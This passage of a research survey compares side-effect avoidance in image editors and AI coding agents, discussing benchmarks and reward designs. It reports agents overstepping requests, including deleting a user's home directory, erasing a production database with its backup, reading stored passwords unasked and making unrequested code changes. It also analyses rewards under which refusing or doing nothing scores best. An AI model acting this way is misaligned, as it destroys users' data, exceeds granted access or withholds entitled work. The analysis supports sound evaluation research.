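The software around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. For Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the range was 5.4% to 27.7%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on which of these programs ran it.

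*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also counts smaller departures from the request. On coding tasks, agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59.33% of cases and changed code they should have preserved in up to 21.5%. On system tasks, they created unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs. These are the highest rates found, not averages, and a leftover script is far less serious than a deleted password file. Goel and colleagues, studying software patches, found that some unrequested tests are useful.

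*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looks at 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The model was a cause in 168, and in 130 it took an action that didn't match what the user wanted, such as deleting files it should have archived. In 38, the model ignored an explicit instruction. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because many command lines treat that character as shorthand for the directory. These reports can't show how often agents fail, and users may be less likely to report an agent that did nothing.

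### Whether the tests also count refusing and stalling

An agent that never acts would have the best record in SABench for unauthorized changes. Its low goal rate would show that it fails to complete tasks, but the benchmark is less strict on the 45 ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, and two emails fit. The agent should ask which one the user means, but the checking program detects only changes, so an agent that refuses or says nothing gets the same score as one that asks a good question.

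The ambiguous tasks also raise the benchmark's main figure, that 12.8% of the runs that met their goal included an unauthorized change. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run counts as meeting its goal. By the published rates, they account for about three quarters of the "successful" runs with unauthorized changes. On the clearly worded tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, which is still a problem because a test of task completion alone would count those runs as successes.

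Qu and colleagues made sure that an agent could complete each task without overstepping, but their overeager rate doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task. An agent that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. For the same reason, the low rates for OpenHands don't show how much of the work it finished or how often it had to ask.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) has the most detailed treatment of inaction. Its benchmark has 2,208 versions of requests to manage software systems, which vary in how clearly they state the aim and the target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. Every task has a known safe action. The scoring separates agents that took that action from those that acted on the wrong target or did too much. It also sorts runs in which the agent didn't act into requests for clarification, refusals and postponements. When the instructions were incomplete,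 agents from Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode mostly guessed.

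## How far the parallel between editors and agents holds

An image editor that returns the photograph untouched and a robot that stays where it is fail in much the same way, and a reward that values restraint too highly can produce both. It is tempting to treat the two problems as one. The argument would run as follows:

1. In both cases, the request names little of what matters.
2. In both, researchers measure restraint as distance from a reference state.
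3. In both, a reward that adds task success and restraint can make doing nothing the best policy.
4. Remedies for one problem should therefore help with the other.

Neither group of researchers seems to have made this argument. Chen and colleagues trace minimal change in image editing to causal inference, while Krakovna and colleagues relate side effects to the frame problem. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* comes closest because it counts unrequested changes to code, files and system settings in one benchmark. The argument below is therefore inferred from their results rather than drawn from a published debate.

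### What requests leave out

The first premise holds up well. Lindner and colleagues split an agent's reward into a part for the task and a part for everything else in its surroundings. Designers are more likely to get the second part wrong, because it has to cover anything the agent might disturb. An editing instruction typically omits this second part. "Add glasses to this portrait" describes the task but not the need to keep the hair, skin and wallpaper unchanged.

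In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) have a robot infer the unstated part of a request from its surroundings. In one of their small simulated worlds, Alice has been walking around a room with a vase in the middle, and the vase is still intact. The robot infers that she cares about vases and goes around this one, although her request mentions only a purple door. In another, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery. One of the two batteries is gone and the train is running, so the robot infers that Alice wants it to keep running and delivers the other battery as well as going to the door. Two robots with impact penalties treat the delivery as a side effect and let the train stop.

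An image editor with that much initiative would over-edit, such as by removing a blemish because people often remove them. It can instead follow the simpler rule of keeping whatever the request doesn't affect, which is safer when evidence is missing. In a third world, for example, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so the robot could infer nothing about her wishes from the fact that it was intact, and broke it.

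*Coding Agents Are Guessing* varies how clearly a request states the action, how clearly it identifies the target, and how far a mistake would spread. The first two have counterparts in editing. "Make her look better" leaves the action open, and "remove the lamp" leaves the target open if there are two lamps. The third has no real counterpart, because a bad edit affects only the output file until somebody uses it.

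### Distance from a world that keeps changing

The second premise is weaker because an agent's world changes by itself. When Shah and colleagues penalized a robot for any departure from the starting state, it immediately broke a toy train to stop it from moving. An image editor has no such incentive, since its source file stays the same.

Some measures designed for agents give absurd results for pictures. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) mentions defining side effects by the difficulty of returning to a desirable earlier state. If the user has kept the original photograph, returning to it takes no effort, so even an edit that ruined a portrait would have no side effects. Attainable utility has a similar problem because it measures how well an agent could still pursue other goals, and a portrait has none. Source code is a partial exception, because a tangled patch makes later changes harder.

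Agents can also do harm without changing anything. Qu and colleagues count an action as overeager if it reads sensitive data, such as stored access keys or command history, without the user's authorization. Reading doesn't change the files, so comparing them with a reference state wouldn't reveal it. An editor can't overstep in this way with the source, because the user has given it the whole source.

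Even for editors, distance from the source is a poor measure of preservation unless it excludes the requested change. Chen and colleagues tested this with images in which every requested recoloring had been made and nothing else had changed. Their checklist method counted no unintended changes, whether the request covered five recolorings or 50, but EditScore's consistency rating varied.

The parallel is closer when someone edits the same picture repeatedly. LME-Bench's turn-by-turn comparison resembles a stepwise baseline, while showing the editor the original at every turn can lead to something like offsetting, where the editor undoes an earlier change. Dorfman and colleagues' editor repainted the stool in its old color, much as the robot put the rescued vase back on the belt, although only the robot was avoiding a penalty. Offsetting can't happen in a single edit, because there is no later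 step in which to undo anything.

### Why a sum can favor doing nothing

The third premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a plan earns a task reward T and causes a deviation d, while doing nothing earns 0 and causes no deviation. The plan's total is T − λd, so doing nothing beats it when

λ > T / d

If every useful plan causes a deviation of at least δ, and none earns a reward above T_max, then doing nothing scores higher than all of them once λ exceeds T_max / δ. In the example of the robot and the vases, the detour had the highest ratio of reward to deviation, 4 / 0.2 = 20, so the robot stayed put when λ was above 20.

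The reward that taught Zhao and colleagues' image editor to copy has the same form. With e for execution, c for consistency and w for the weight on execution,

w·e + (1 − w)·c = (1 − w) + w·[e − λ(1 − c)], where λ = (1 − w) / w

The first term on the right is the same for every output, so the bracket determines which output scores highest. The bracket is a task reward minus a penalty on the deviation, 1 − c. Equal weights correspond to λ = 1, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to λ ≈ 0.67.

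An editor can in principle complete its task with zero deviation, but an agent may not be able to. A general impact penalty counts the eggs broken to make an omelette, so even a perfectly skilled agent told to make one incurs the penalty. A perfect edit should have a consistency of 1, because the judge is supposed to ignore requested and implied changes. Its deviation is then 0, and it beats copying at any λ. Zhao and colleagues' editor collapsed although a better policy existed, whereas doing nothing may earn an agent the most reward if its penalty is too high. More skill could therefore prevent the editor's collapse, but it might not make acting worthwhile for the agent. The editor also faces an unavoidable penalty if the judge wrongly counts an implied change as damage, such as snow in an edit that changes the season to winter.

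Zhao and colleagues' product rule, e × (0.6 + 0.4·c), removes the threshold. Any edit with e above 0 scores at least 0.6·e, so it beats copying even if some damage is unavoidable.

### Would a product rule suit agents?

In Qu and colleagues' test, a folder held two trash files and the only copy of some passwords. The table applies the rule to an agent told to clean up that folder, using invented scores and replacing consistency with safety.

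| Action | Task | Safety | Zhao and colleagues' rule | Task × safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only the two trash files | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete one trash file and ask about the rest | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delete everything | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ask before deleting anything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete only the passwords | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, an agent that deletes everything scores higher than one that cautiously leaves the job half finished, so completing the task can outweigh serious harm. Multiplying the task score directly by the safety score fixes that case, but an agent that can't complete the task then scores 0 whether it asks a question or destroys the passwords, so it has no incentive to be careful. The safety score also can't go below 0, so losing one password file could count the same as losing a company's database.

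These faults matter less in a photo editor than in an agent, because the user can discard a ruined picture as easily as an unchanged one and still has the original.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) can be used to test the rule on real agents. One of its tasks asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another, without adding the same lines again if the script is run twice. One agent met this requirement by emptying one of the files, which the user had not asked it to do. Hidden programs check each result separately for task success and for one specific harm.

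The last column below is calculated by giving 1 for success without the harm, 0.6 for success with it and 0 for failure.

| Agent | Task completed | Completed with harm | Completed without harm | Average under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% | 0.68 |

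Claude Opus 4.8 ranks above GPT-5.5 Pro because it completed more tasks overall, even though it completed the fewest without harm. That ranking would be a bad guide for choosing an agent to run on a live system.

The harm rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers reworded 200 ordinary tasks until a weaker agent both completed the task and caused harm, then kept the 150 best-rated results. People reviewed 25 of these and judged 21 to be valid tests.

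Ranking the goals is an alternative to adding or multiplying them. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to maximize one reward first, then a second as far as the first allows, and so on. If "change nothing" comes first, doing nothing is again the best choice, but if the task comes first, the agent will accept any amount of harm to complete it. A more promising order is to avoid serious harm, then do the task, then limit minor side effects. But somebody has to define serious harm, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could list every possible accident.

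Sometimes an agent should do nothing. In some of the methods surveyed in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), the agent stops if it can't avoid the side effects. An image editor rarely has a good reason to do nothing, so a rule that always ranks doing nothing last suits editors much better than agents.

### Which other remedies transfer

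Editing researchers have already tried something like an impact penalty. Earlier causal methods penalized the L1 distance between the latents before and after an edit, which was meant to keep most of the latent unchanged. Chen and colleagues explain why this works badly in large editors. The penalty tends to shrink all the differences a little instead of eliminating most of them, and the decoder is so complex that changing even a few numbers in the latent can alter the whole picture.

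Another idea from research on agents has done better. Amodei and colleagues suggested learning a penalty for side effects from many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Judges such as FIRM-Edit-8B and PreserveReward do roughly this for pictures, by learning from many kinds of edit what counts as damage. Their developers had an easier job, because a judge receives the whole source and output, while an agent's side effects may be on a computer that nobody checks.

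Chen and colleagues' separate advantages can remove information about how serious an agent's side effects are. Suppose 16 attempts at a task are equally safe except for one, which is less safe. After rescaling, that attempt's safety score is √15, or about 3.9, standard deviations below the average, however bad the harm was. Leaving a stray draft file would get the same penalty as deleting a database, so an agent would need a separate limit on serious harm. Losing this information matters less in image editing, where side effects differ less in seriousness.

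Research on both editors and agents could use a better account of causes. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what depends on what, to separate useful offsetting, such as closing the front door, from harmful offsetting. The agent could reverse the effects of its actions, except those that follow from reaching the goal. The same kind of graph would help an editor find the changes an instruction implies, although Gui's tests suggest that models would leave out many dependencies.

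### Coding agents as the intermediate case

A coding agent edits files as an editor does, but it can also affect things outside them, so the argument holds for only some of its actions.

| Action | Can a saved copy undo it? | Does comparing the files before and after reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an unrelated function | Yes | Yes |
| Emptying a file after merging it into another | Yes | Yes |
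| Deleting a database and its only backup | No | Yes |
| Making a private file public for a minute | Not if someone has read it | No |
| Reading stored passwords | No | No |
| Emailing a customer | No | No |

*VeriHarm-Bench* has the blind spot in the fourth row, because its tests check only the final state. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* also examines logs of the agent's commands and their effects on other services. For each task, it lists what the agent should change and what must stay untouched, similar to an edit mask for a computer system.

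In image editing, the strongest protection is compositing, which prevents the model from changing anything outside the chosen region. The coding equivalent is a tool that can change only one function. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* tested this with two agent programs running Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The table shows how often the agents made unintended changes to the user's code or its built-in documentation.

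| Protection | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 16.9% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 11.7% | 18.6% |
| Rules and restricted tools chosen for each task | 0.3% | 10.7% |

Written rules alone made little difference. The restricted tools nearly eliminated the problem in smolagents but not in OpenHands, where the agent could still use the ordinary file editor and shell commands. Compositing is reliable because the model has no other way to change the final picture. A coding agent usually has several ways to change a file, so a restriction works only if it covers all of them.

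Restrictions can also stop useful work. When smolagents got all the special tools at once, without the rules, its task failure rate rose from 32% to 53%, which the researchers attribute to too much choice. When a second model picked the tools and rules for each task, the rate fell to 24%.

Saving the original is another remedy that only partly carries over from editors to agents, because a backup protects the user only if the agent can't reach it. The Cursor agent that erased a company's production database was supposed to be working on a staging system, a separate copy for testing. The backup was on the same storage volume, so the agent destroyed it too.

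*The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a scoring guide that sensibly rates coding agents from 0 to 4 on several separate points, including whether they changed only what was necessary, how they handled destructive operations, and how easily the user could reverse the changes. A low-risk, reversible deletion gets a 3, and one that loses data gets a 0. A sprawling but reversible patch therefore loses points for different reasons than a short command that destroys data.

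The user can review changes to files afterward, much as one compares an edited photograph with the original. But the agent has to ask before taking an action that a saved copy can't undo. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact penalty as a sign that the system needs feedback, so the agent could ask for it instead of stopping. Questions help only if people consider them, however. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites as a sign of pressure to reduce confirmations. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who approves nearly every prompt may stop reading them.

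Asking only about irreversible actions would reduce the number of prompts, provided the agent can recognize them. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, however, cues that an action would affect shared or production systems barely reduced how often agents went ahead. When they acted, they chose a wrong target or exceeded the necessary scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model.
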